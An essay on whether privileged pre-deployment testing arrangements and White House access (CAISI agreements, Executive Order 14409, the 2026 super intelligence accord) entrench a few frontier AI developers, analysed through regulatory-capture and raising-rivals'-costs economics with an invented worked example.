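# Does Privileged Early Access to Regulators Entrench a Few Frontier AI Developers?

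## What early access to regulators means in frontier AI

A frontier developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The few such companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 several have let government testers examine new models before public release, a practice known as pre-deployment testing. The same companies also make safety pledges at the White House, discuss draft rules with the people writing them and meet the officials who might one day regulate them. Early access here means a standing arrangement in which a developer shows a regulator its unreleased models and, in return or as a result, deals with that regulator before other companies do. No US agency licenses AI models, so "regulator" is used loosely here to cover the Commerce Department's testing centre, the security agencies and the White House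 itself.

Critics think early access helps the leading companies keep everyone else out. Others think it mostly burdens those companies, which hand over secrets and then wait, or that it matters little compared with the price of computing power. The terms of access vary a good deal, and much of the disagreement comes from people having different terms in mind.

### The pledges of 2023 and the first testing agreements

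The series begins with the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, which President Biden announced on 21 July 2023. A voluntary commitment is a company's public pledge to a government, with no legal penalty for breaking it. Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments, according to *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale. They promised, among other things, to test models for security problems before deployment, share information about managing risks and invest in cybersecurity, according to *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from the privacy group EPIC. The arrangement gave no agency a right to see a model and gave the companies nothing they could enforce, though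 it publicly placed them among the firms the White House dealt with first.

The promise to test became a procedure a year later, on 29 August 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the companies give the institute access to major new models before and after public release, and the two sides jointly research how to measure and reduce risks. The companies also get feedback on possible safety improvements. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda are not legally binding.

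OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the deal and, in a statement quoted in SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*, stressed that such testing should happen "at the national level". That arrangement is also commercially convenient, since one national tester is less trouble than a different one in every state. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that other frontier developers had no such agreement and that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

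Britain had started earlier, with governments and developers agreeing on testing at the 2023 AI safety summit. A new British AI Safety Institute would carry out the tests with the participating companies, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. In 2024 the institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared the results with its American counterpart, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication. The institute has since been renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

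Two later British memoranda give more of the terms. In the UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, which runs for 36 months, the company grants UK AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, the two sides expect to exchange technical information about models' capabilities and risks. Neither memorandum is legally binding. The OpenAI memorandum also has a procurement clause, apparently meant to keep the partnership from influencing later purchasing decisions.

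The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the practical help that companies get from UK AISI. Its specialists look for vulnerabilities in leading models and help to strengthen their safeguards, with Anthropic and OpenAI as partners. The system is voluntary, but that may change. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary approach but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

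### The CAISI agreements of May 2026

The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by November 2026 it was called CAISSI. On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The two older partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. This brought the number of companies with standing arrangements to five.

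Developers give CAISI more access than Anthropic and OpenAI publicly promised in 2024. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply versions of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise block. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and tests can run in classified environments. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models.

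For developers, NIST lists information-sharing and support for "voluntary product improvements". It also notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had designated CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and best practice in commercial AI, so companies' main contact on these matters is also the office that tests their models. NIST's announcement lists no penalty for a developer that stops cooperating.

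### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave the security agencies a leading role in reviewing models and told officials to have the review process ready within 60 days.

Officials develop classified benchmarks for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, then decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development would qualify. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose together which organisations, called trusted partners, may use the new model before the public can.

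In the executive order, the review of up to 30 days comes before release to the trusted partners, so the public may wait longer than a month. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the review as coming before public release. A draft from May had a 90-day window, and Trump put off signing it after industry pushback, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

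Participation is voluntary. Clause 3(c) bars reading the section as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The boilerplate at the end of the order matters as much to a newcomer, because it provides that the order creates no right enforceable in court. A developer that wants to join therefore cannot sue under the order if officials are slow to answer.

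Companies can still feel pressure to join a voluntary scheme. The order contains no penalty for staying out, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, warn that companies outside may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early use of federal cybersecurity resources and being selected as trusted partners. This is a law firm's forecast based on the order's text, written before anyone had gone through the process. According to the Congressional Research Service, participants may get closer security collaboration but also face harder questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of attempts to make it misbehave. The same briefing mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so the government can impose some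 requirements on developers even though the review framework is voluntary.

### The accord of September 2026 and its deadlines

The latest arrangement is of a different kind. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Zuckerberg had circulated the draft, and Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft attended the lunch but did not sign (Stan, *'This is a start'*, 2026).

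The companies agreed to set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives the reports.

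They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. As Mascellino describes them, none of the four layers requires a company to show the government a model.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it adds no legal requirement. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote a line from the text that in time it may make sense to "codify these steps into laws and regulations". They add that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. If Congress did turn the four layers into law, the signatories would have a head start in complying. For now, Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, treats the accord as formal self-regulation, and the people close to it disagree about what comes next. Amodei called it only "a start",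 while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

A government task force called Super Intelligence Force oversees the accord. It began work in October on a 120-day clock and told the companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December its members met the six companies and agreed on dates, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for the controls and will "aim" to have its board committee meet. The pledges remain voluntary, and auditors have no deadline for finishing an audit (Stan, 2026, *White House says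 AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

### Access to models and access to officials

"Access" can mean the government's access to a company's model, as in pre-deployment testing, or the company's access to officials, as at a White House lunch. Giving the government access to a model takes staff time, causes some delay and risks a leak. The Congressional Research Service warns that a store of sensitive model details in federal systems could itself attract attackers. Contact with officials takes little effort and may be very valuable to the company. Critics of "privileged access" usually mean this contact, while defenders usually answer by pointing to the burden of the tests, so both can be right.

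Companies often have both kinds of access, but some have only one. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign the September accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the five companies with testing agreements in May. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX) are on both lists. If all the benefit came from being tested, Meta should have benefited less than Google. If it came from knowing the president, Microsoft should have gained little from being tested and lost much by not signing. Comparing four or five giant companies cannot show which explanation is right, because they differ in too many other ways, but the lists do show that no single measure of "access" fits them all.

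### What a company might gain

Advance knowledge of the tests is the most concrete of the possible privileges. The benchmarks under Executive Order 14409 are classified, and officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The wider review framework is also unpublished. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’*, reported that only a select group of companies knew its contents after the White House went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August. A developer that knows what the testers look for can plan its training, safeguards and launch date around the threshold, while others may find out late. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that smaller developers complained about the secrecy. In September a coalition of advocates used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*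 (2026) to ask Trump to publish the framework. There is a case for keeping some of it secret, since a public test of hacking ability would show attackers what to aim at and let developers train to the test. This is a stronger reason to withhold the test questions than the rules for taking part.

Early access can also give developers influence over standards. Trump ordered officials to design the review framework "with AI developers", and the accord provides for regular meetings at which its signatories work out best practice. Companies that take part may propose what they already do, even without bad intentions. A large developer may sincerely believe that its own audit process is the right one, and officials may have no other example to work from.

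Faster clearance is harder to define because US law doesn't require models to be cleared. But the review period is "up to" 30 days, so one company's model could be reviewed faster than another's. Testers who have already examined four of a company's models know its systems and staff. Participation can also be a disadvantage, since a developer that stays out of the scheme doesn't have to wait for a review. Hayes and colleagues warn companies that depend on the newest models that the delay may affect them too.

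A developer could benefit from appearing to have government approval even if officials have approved nothing. A bank choosing between two models may prefer the one that a government has tested, whatever the tests found. CAISI's announcement describes measurement and research and doesn't mention certifying models as safe, so the benefit would come from how buyers interpret the relationship. It would be larger in government purchasing, where Levi and colleagues expect developers that don't participate to be at a disadvantage.

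Personal contacts are the least visible form of access. After the September lunch, Trump took reporters' questions on the White House driveway for about half an hour with the chief executives standing behind him, according to Reuters in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). At the December meeting, the companies met the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, and the head of the White House science office. Few start-up founders have contacts like these to call when a rule causes them problems. Contact may now be more collective. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), published on a small news site, reports that communication will run through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. If so, membership of the forum becomes part of the privilege. Contacts are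 not always an asset. Axios reported that a former Anthropic employee who became director of CAISI in 2026 was pushed out after four days.

Early access also gives companies free expert help, though critics mention this less. Government specialists with unusual skills and, in the United States, access to classified knowledge find faults in a company's model and tell the company about them. This is good for the public, and it may also leave the tested company with a safer product than a rival could afford to build alone.

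### A claim that evidence could settle

Testing the criticism requires defining three terms. An incumbent is a firm already established in a market. A barrier to entry is a cost or delay that burdens newcomers more than incumbents. Security clearances are a plausible example. Levi and colleagues advise developers to obtain or maintain them for the classified evaluations, which is easy for a company with cleared staff but slow for a company without any. Entrenchment is a lasting gain in the leaders' market position that comes from something other than better or cheaper products. Delaying a rival by a month would count only if the effects lasted. Government help with safety is a borderline case because it improves the product, but only for firms that can get it.

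Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's efforts steer regulation towards its own interest and away from the public's. It differs from entrenchment, which can happen without capture if honest officials write tests around the only models they have seen. Companies can also capture a regulator without entrenching themselves, if they persuade a government to adopt rules so lax that every newcomer benefits too.

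The question is therefore whether the leaders' position would be weaker under the same tests, thresholds and waiting times if no developer had a privileged relationship with regulators. Developers would still need contact with regulators, since nobody can test an unreleased model without talking to its maker, but that contact would be on equal terms. There would be published rules for taking part, a place in the queue for any developer whose model qualifies, and standards meetings open to companies that have not signed any agreement.

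A little notation keeps the parts separate. Let L be the leaders' advantage over the next companies, measured say in months. Write L(oversight, privilege), with 1 for present and 0 for absent. The total effect of the present system splits in two:

L(1,1) − L(0,0) = [L(1,0) − L(0,0)] + [L(1,1) − L(1,0)]

The first bracket is the effect of oversight that treats all companies alike. It may be positive, because a fixed compliance cost weighs more on a small company. The second bracket is the effect of the privilege, and the criticism of early access depends on it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the lead is eight months with no oversight, eleven with open oversight and twelve under the present system. Regulation would then have added four months to the lead, three from oversight itself and one from early access. The second bracket could also be negative if participants wait for reviews that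 their competitors skip.

The privileges are hard to separate from the oversight because the American system is voluntary, and companies may take part because of what they get. If the privileges were removed, some developers might stop submitting their models, which would reduce oversight. The Congressional Research Service lists refusal by major developers as a possible gap in the order's coverage. A government with legal power to require tests would face less of this trade-off, or none.

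People often ask whether the companies have influence, which is easier to answer than whether early access entrenches them. The companies plainly have some influence. But if industry pressure brought about the cut in the review window from 90 days to 30, that change would shorten the wait for any participating developer, including one that entered the market last week. Influence of that kind may be good or bad for safety, but it doesn't by itself entrench anyone.

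The market can also be concentrated for reasons unrelated to regulators, such as the cost of chips. Governments choose to test companies that already lead, so tested companies would differ from the rest even if testing had no effect. This is called a selection effect. The lists of participating companies have also changed. Inflection AI signed the White House commitments in 2023 but was not among the companies in the 2026 testing agreements or the accord. xAI was absent in 2023 and had joined both by the end of September 2026. Signing in 2023 did not keep Inflection among the leaders, and xAI became one without having signed then, though a company backed by Elon Musk is a poor guide to the prospects of an ordinary newcomer.

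Better evidence would compare developers of similar capability under the same rules, some with early access to regulators and some without. If the criticism is right, developers without access should take longer to release a comparable model to customers, or lose sales to tested rivals for reasons other than quality and price. The gap should narrow once the government publishes its framework or opens the process. If they release as quickly and sell as well as before, or if publication changes nothing, the privilege is probably small, however close the companies and officials appear.

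## Economic theory: how access could shut out rivals, and how it could fail to

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI "czar", accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was answering an essay by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had described himself as "deeply afraid" of AI's trajectory (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic and the administration agreed in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

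Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He pointed to SB 53, a California law Anthropic had supported, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei added that he would prefer one federal standard to differing state laws, and that hurting start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them are its customers.

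The point about customers is weaker than it looks, because a rule can spare the start-ups that build products on Anthropic's model and still hurt those that compete with it by training their own. The exemption is better evidence, but it helps small companies far more than it helps Anthropic's nearest rivals, which earn too much to qualify.

In August 2026, Sacks said again that Anthropic was using fear of AI to get strict rules that only Anthropic could easily meet, which would remove competition from start-ups and open-source models. Amodei wrote that his company tries "very hard" to propose rules that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies while *advantaging* smaller competitors". He accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but attributed this to the computing power that models need. Sacks answered that a regulator, which he called "a DMV for AI" after the offices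 that issue American driving licences, would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". Kahn (2026), who reported the exchange in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, sided mostly with Amodei. He wrote that big restaurant chains probably find it easier to comply with food safety rules than small ones do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants. His point about restaurants is fair, but opening one costs far less than training a frontier model.

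Sacks's two complaints are in some tension. If a regulator makes every model queue, the leaders lose sales too, so they have little obvious reason to want a queue. The complaints are consistent only if the leaders wait less than everyone else or can better withstand the delay.

Much of this repeats suspicions raised about OpenAI in 2023. On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman suggested to a Senate subcommittee that the government combine "licensing and testing requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities (The Washington Times, 2023). He proposed an American or global agency that could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards" (PBS, 2023). A licensing requirement is a stronger barrier than anything in the American system today, because a developer without a licence cannot lawfully release its model.

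That July, Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing would probably be ineffective or counterproductive and would concentrate power. In October Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain who had taught Altman at Stanford, said that licensing "would crush innovation" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Ng thought some large companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open source, and he called that fear "a weapon for lobbyists" (LinuxInsider, *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*). Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a similar accusation that autumn against the heads of the leading laboratories. He thought their lobbying would leave a few companies in control of AI. Meta was giving away open-weight models at the time, so it had something to lose from licensing.

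None of these people explain in much detail how rules would shut rivals out. Economists have studied this for more than fifty years and have found several mechanisms, which depend on different conditions and don't all lead to entrenchment.

### Stigler: regulation as something an industry acquires

The economist George Stigler wrote in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "designed and operated primarily for" the industry's benefit. People now cite the article as the source of the idea of "regulatory capture", although, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, he never used the phrase in it.

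Stigler asked why American oil refiners preferred import quotas to a cash subsidy. The quotas cost the country $5 billion or more a year in higher prices, when a cash payment of $2.5 billion would have pleased the industry just as much. His answer was that refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refiner it attracted, while a quota given to existing firms stays with them. He concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry, and that regulators will often slow the growth of new firms as well.

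He gave three examples of regulators limiting entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The federal deposit insurer had used its powers to cut the rate of entry into commercial banking by 60%. The number of licensed trucking companies kept falling, even though the freight they carried grew greatly and more than 5,000 applicants a year still sought certificates.

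The political side of the theory concerns who finds it worthwhile to organise. If a rule earns a firm millions and costs each voter a few dollars, the firm will push hard for it, while many of the voters will never hear of it. Stigler conjectured that a more concentrated industry can put more resources into a campaign. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so it fits that description about as well as any industry could.

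For early access, the oil puzzle suggests asking whether newcomers can claim the same benefit. Free computing time for any qualified developer would resemble the cash subsidy, since each newcomer would dilute the benefit. A standing relationship with the government's testers is more like the quota, because staff time and security clearances are scarce and the companies that already have such a relationship have no reason to ask the government to admit others.

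Stigler also described limits on what an industry can get from regulation, which people who cite him tend to leave out. Small firms have votes and sympathetic legislators, so they usually do better under regulation than their size would justify. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. Regulatory procedure also adds costs, and one study he cites found gas prices 5 to 6% higher where a federal commission had to review them. Finally, the political process gives powerful outsiders a say in the industry's decisions.

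The refinery figures matter for the argument between Sacks and Amodei. Under Stigler's theory, small firms should get concessions even when the industry controls its own regulation, so SB 53's exemption for small companies can't settle whether there is capture. The exemption would be stronger evidence against capture if it covered a company close enough to the frontier to take the leaders' customers.

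Stigler tested whether larger and more urban occupations obtained licensing laws earlier, and he reported that the correlations were small and that more than half of the coefficients were not significant. According to ProMarket, the first of five weaknesses in his article is that its most famous sentence is overstated. The economist Sam Peltzman has defended a softer version. As Conversable Economist (2022) summarises it, a rule can be good for health or safety on balance and still reduce competition. For example, large drug companies can afford to prove that a drug is safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and the American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to exit. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has gone further and modelled how early entrants can gain from a regulator that nobody has captured.

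The softer version is easier to believe of AI testing because it doesn't require a deliberate plan to shut out rivals. If it is right, Amodei could be sincere and Sacks could still be partly right about the effect.

### Salop and Scheffman: when a rival's costs are worth paying for

Stigler explained why firms might want rules that keep others out, but such rules usually impose costs on the firms that ask for them too. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) worked out when those firms still profit despite the costs.

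In the model, one dominant firm sets the price, and a "competitive fringe" of small firms takes that price as given. The dominant firm serves the demand the fringe doesn't meet. If a new product standard raises the fringe's cost per unit, the fringe supplies less, and the dominant firm can sell its old quantity at a higher price. The standard also raises the dominant firm's costs, but the firm still gains if the price it can charge at that quantity rises by more than its average cost.

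How far the price rises depends on how customers and the fringe respond. For small changes the condition works out as:

r × s(1 − m) / [s(1 − m) + d] > a

Here r is the rise in the fringe's cost of producing one more unit, a is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, and m is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticities s and d are the percentages by which the fringe increases supply and customers cut their purchases, respectively, when the price rises 1%.

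Suppose, with invented values, that the dominant firm has 80% of the market, s is 2 and d is 0.5. A rule that adds $1 to the fringe's cost per unit lets the dominant firm raise its price by about 44 cents, so the firm profits if the rule costs it less than that per unit. If customers are much more willing to leave, with d equal to 4, the figure falls to 9 cents.

Raising rivals' costs has advantages over the better-known strategy of selling at a loss until rivals go bankrupt. The dominant firm needn't lose money first or drive anyone out, and the higher costs can be hard to reverse, which makes the threat more credible. Salop and Scheffman give the example of a mandatory product standard that excludes rivals at almost no cost to the firm behind it. A leading AI developer that already has a safety team, an audit process and cleared staff might be in that position if its own practice became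 the national standard.

AI testing fits the economic model badly because the model requires a rule that reaches rivals, and a voluntary scheme reaches only the companies that join. If customers can switch to an open-weight model whose maker has had no contact with American officials, the leaders have raised only their own costs. That may be why critics worry so much about voluntary commitments turning into law.

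Testing is also largely a fixed cost. Examining a model before release takes about the same work whether a thousand people will use it or a hundred million, so it adds little to the cost of serving each extra customer and need not raise prices. Fixed costs instead affect whether firms enter or stay in the market. Salop and Scheffman briefly note that if average costs rise enough, some fringe firms leave and others decide not to enter. *Raising rivals fixed costs* extends the theory to these effects. For frontier AI, this means that start-ups that are never founded matter more than those that complain, though they are much harder to count.

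Salop and Scheffman show that smaller rivals' profits can rise or fall when their costs go up, because the market price goes up too. Where barriers to entry already protect an industry, a cost increase that hits every firm can raise profits for the whole group at customers' expense. A second-tier developer that welcomes strict testing may therefore expect to profit from it.

A critique from the Cato Institute rejected the whole approach, calling these theories "no more valid than the widely discarded predatory pricing stories". For AI, the safer conclusion is that the leaders gain by this route if the rule binds their competitors, costs them more than it costs the leaders, and leaves customers with few alternatives.

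### Laffont and Tirole: an agency that keeps what it learns

Early access gives a regulator information that it could hardly get otherwise. Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, showed how an industry can capture such information.

Their model has a firm, an agency and Congress. The firm knows whether its technology is low-cost or high-cost, but Congress can't tell a high-cost firm from a low-cost one that isn't trying very hard. A low-cost firm can therefore pose as a high-cost one, collect a payment meant to cover higher costs, and keep the difference, which economists call an informational rent. The agency tries to find out which type the firm is. With some probability it succeeds, and then it can either tell Congress or claim to have found nothing, but it can't invent evidence.

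The firm will pay for silence. Outright bribes are uncommon, and Laffont and Tirole (1988), in the working-paper version, list the more usual currencies: the hope of a job later, personal friendships, restraint in criticising the agency's management in public, and pressure through elected officials who matter to the agency. These are inefficient ways to pay someone. If λ is the extra cost to the firm of delivering a benefit that officials value at one dollar, the agency will report honestly as long as

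(1 + λ) × (reward for reporting) ≥ the firm's rent

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agency's silence is worth $100 million to the firm and that a dollar's worth of favours costs the firm two dollars, so λ is 1. The firm can then offer the agency at most $50 million of value, and Congress must make honest reporting worth at least that much to the agency. In the model, Congress both pays a reward for honest reporting and reduces what silence is worth to the firm. It does the second by giving the firm a contract closer to simple reimbursement of costs, so that a low-cost firm gains less from hiding that its costs are low. The drawback for the public is that the firm has less incentive to be efficient.

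AI testing resembles this structure quite closely. A developer knows more about its model than anyone else, CAISI's testers learn some of what it knows, and Congress and the public learn what the testers pass on. When the benchmarks are classified, outsiders can't distinguish a tester who found nothing from one who found something and kept quiet. Laffont and Tirole's remedy is to lower the stakes. In AI testing, that would mean leaving less to officials' private judgement, for instance by publishing criteria for what counts as a covered frontier model and setting a fixed review time for all developers.

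But their model describes a single monopoly, or an industry that acts as one, with no rivals and no one trying to enter. It is a theory of capture and doesn't directly cover entrenchment. Concluding that access entrenches developers requires a further assumption, such as an agency that overlooks poor results from developers it knows but reports them from developers it doesn't.

In the model, an interest group's power can hurt it, because Congress sees the danger and tightens the terms in advance. Groups that look like opponents can also end up on the same side. In one version, an environmental group wants less production and the firm wants its rent. Both do better when Congress is uninformed, so their pressures add up. AI companies and safety advocates could align in the same way, although the coalition that asked Trump to publish the review framework wanted less secrecy.

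### Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett: volunteering before the law arrives

Frontier developers have also promised things that no law requires. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explain such promises as a way to prevent stricter laws.

Consumers will organise to campaign for a law only if it would improve their position by more than the campaign costs. Firms can therefore prevent a campaign by giving consumers part of what they want. In an invented example, a strict law is worth 30 to consumers and a campaign costs them 10, so they would campaign and end up with 20. If firms first adopt voluntary restraints worth 21, the law would add only 9, and consumers would not campaign. The firms avoid the strict law, and consumers have 21 instead of 20.

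So forestalling a law doesn't have to harm the public. In the example, consumers do slightly better because nobody spends anything on a fight, but this depends on the promises being kept. Courts can enforce the law worth 30, while a pledge worth 21 when it is made may be worth much less two years later.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that an increased threat led firms to cut their releases. This supports the claim that firms respond to the threat, but it is weaker evidence that the cuts prevented any law.

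Experiments fill part of that gap. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, researchers described voluntary environmental programmes to voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. Preferences stated in an experiment may not predict votes in Congress, but the result is harder to dismiss because officials took part.

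That last finding complicates the case against early access. A company trying to keep its privileges to itself should want few participants, but one trying to head off legislation should want every company to take part, including its rivals. The White House accord has only six companies, but they include most of the ones a senator would know.

The effect on newcomers depends on what the law that never passed would have required. A newcomer benefits as much as the leaders do from the absence of a law requiring costly licences, but loses from the absence of one guaranteeing equal treatment and published criteria. If Congress later copies the voluntary standard into law, the theory of raising rivals' costs also applies. De Bettignies and Robinson also describe firms that lobby for bad rules and then earn credit for behaving better than the rules require. In their model, this can raise or lower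 social welfare, depending on how much political influence costs.

### When closeness works against the leaders

Amodei's claim that rules can slow the leaders and help everyone else also makes economic sense under the right conditions. If review applies only above a threshold of capability, only the companies at the frontier have to wait. A follower just below the threshold can release its model during the leader's review and win customers who would otherwise have bought the leader's better model. Going first is also a disadvantage because testers use the leader's models to learn what to look for and how long testing takes.

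The advantage lasts only while the follower stays below the threshold. A small company that crosses it faces the same review as Google, with far fewer people to handle the work. An exemption based on revenue would still protect that company. The choice of threshold therefore determines whether a promising newcomer gets help at every stage or only until it threatens the leaders.

Published test methods would also help newcomers. Working out how to measure whether a model can assist with a cyberattack is slow and expensive, but copying an existing method costs very little. If the leading companies and the government share the cost of developing tests and then publish them, the leaders in effect subsidise their future competitors. A newcomer could run the tests itself and arrive at the regulator knowing roughly what to expect. Classifying the benchmarks, which governments do for reasons unrelated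 to competition, removes most of this benefit.

The government also gains leverage over a company when officials can hold up its revenue. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) warned in May that an administration with power over releases could extract concessions from developers. Officials might first request guardrails against cyberweapons and later ask a developer to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. He cited China as a precedent. It began registering algorithms in 2022 and extended the requirement to generative AI services in 2023, and regulators then began withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology.

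Loesel thought voluntary testing at CAISI was safe by comparison, and recommended it. The distinction may be less firm than he hoped, because the administration has already acted outside any licensing scheme to make Anthropic suspend access to a model. Officials can also most easily ask favours of the companies they know best. A newcomer unknown in Washington avoids such requests, though it would have much less power to refuse one.

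### A worked example

An example with invented figures illustrates how these forces add up. A leader earns $10 billion a year and an entrant earns $200 million. Each spends $10 million a year on its relationship with the testers and releases one major model a year. The leader gets clearance in 10 days and the entrant in 30. For simplicity, assume that each company loses a full day's revenue for every day it waits.

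The leader earns about $27.4 million a day, so 10 days cost it $274 million. The $10 million for testing brings the total to $284 million, or 2.8% of its annual revenue. The entrant earns about $548,000 a day, so 30 days cost it $16.4 million. The same $10 million for testing brings its total to $26.4 million, or 13.2% of its annual revenue.

The leader loses over ten times as much money, and the entrant loses almost five times as much of what it has. Changing the rules changes the result:

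| Treatment | Leader's loss | Entrant's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leader waits 10 days, entrant 30 | 2.8% | 13.2% |
| Both wait 10 days | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| Both wait 30 days | 8.3% | 13.2% |
| Leader waits 30 days, entrant is exempt | 8.3% | 0% |

When the leader has faster clearance, the entrant is 10.4 percentage points worse off. If both wait 10 days, the gap is 4.9 points, all from the fixed cost of testing. Equal oversight therefore accounts for a little under half of the disadvantage. The other 5.5 points come from privilege, through the difference in waiting time. If the government exempts the entrant and makes the leader wait 30 days, the advantage reverses and the leader is 8.3 points worse off.

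These results depend heavily on the assumption about lost revenue. A real company keeps selling its old models while a new one is under review. If only a tenth of revenue depends on the new model, the first row of the table becomes 0.4% for the leader and 5.8% for the entrant. Nearly all of that gap comes from the fixed cost, so equal waiting times would barely narrow it. But an entrant may have only one product. If all of its revenue depends on the launch, and only a tenth of the leader's does, the leader loses 0.4% and the entrant 13.2%.

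Under the example's original assumption, clearance in 10 days instead of 30 is worth $548 million a year to the leader and $11 million to the entrant. Even if both care equally about speed, the leader can justify a far larger staff in Washington to fight for a faster place in the queue. This is Stigler's point about concentrated stakes, and it holds even if no one intends to harm the entrant.

### Observations that would tell the theories apart

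The theories overlap, and a photograph of chief executives at the White House fits all of them. They differ in what should happen next.

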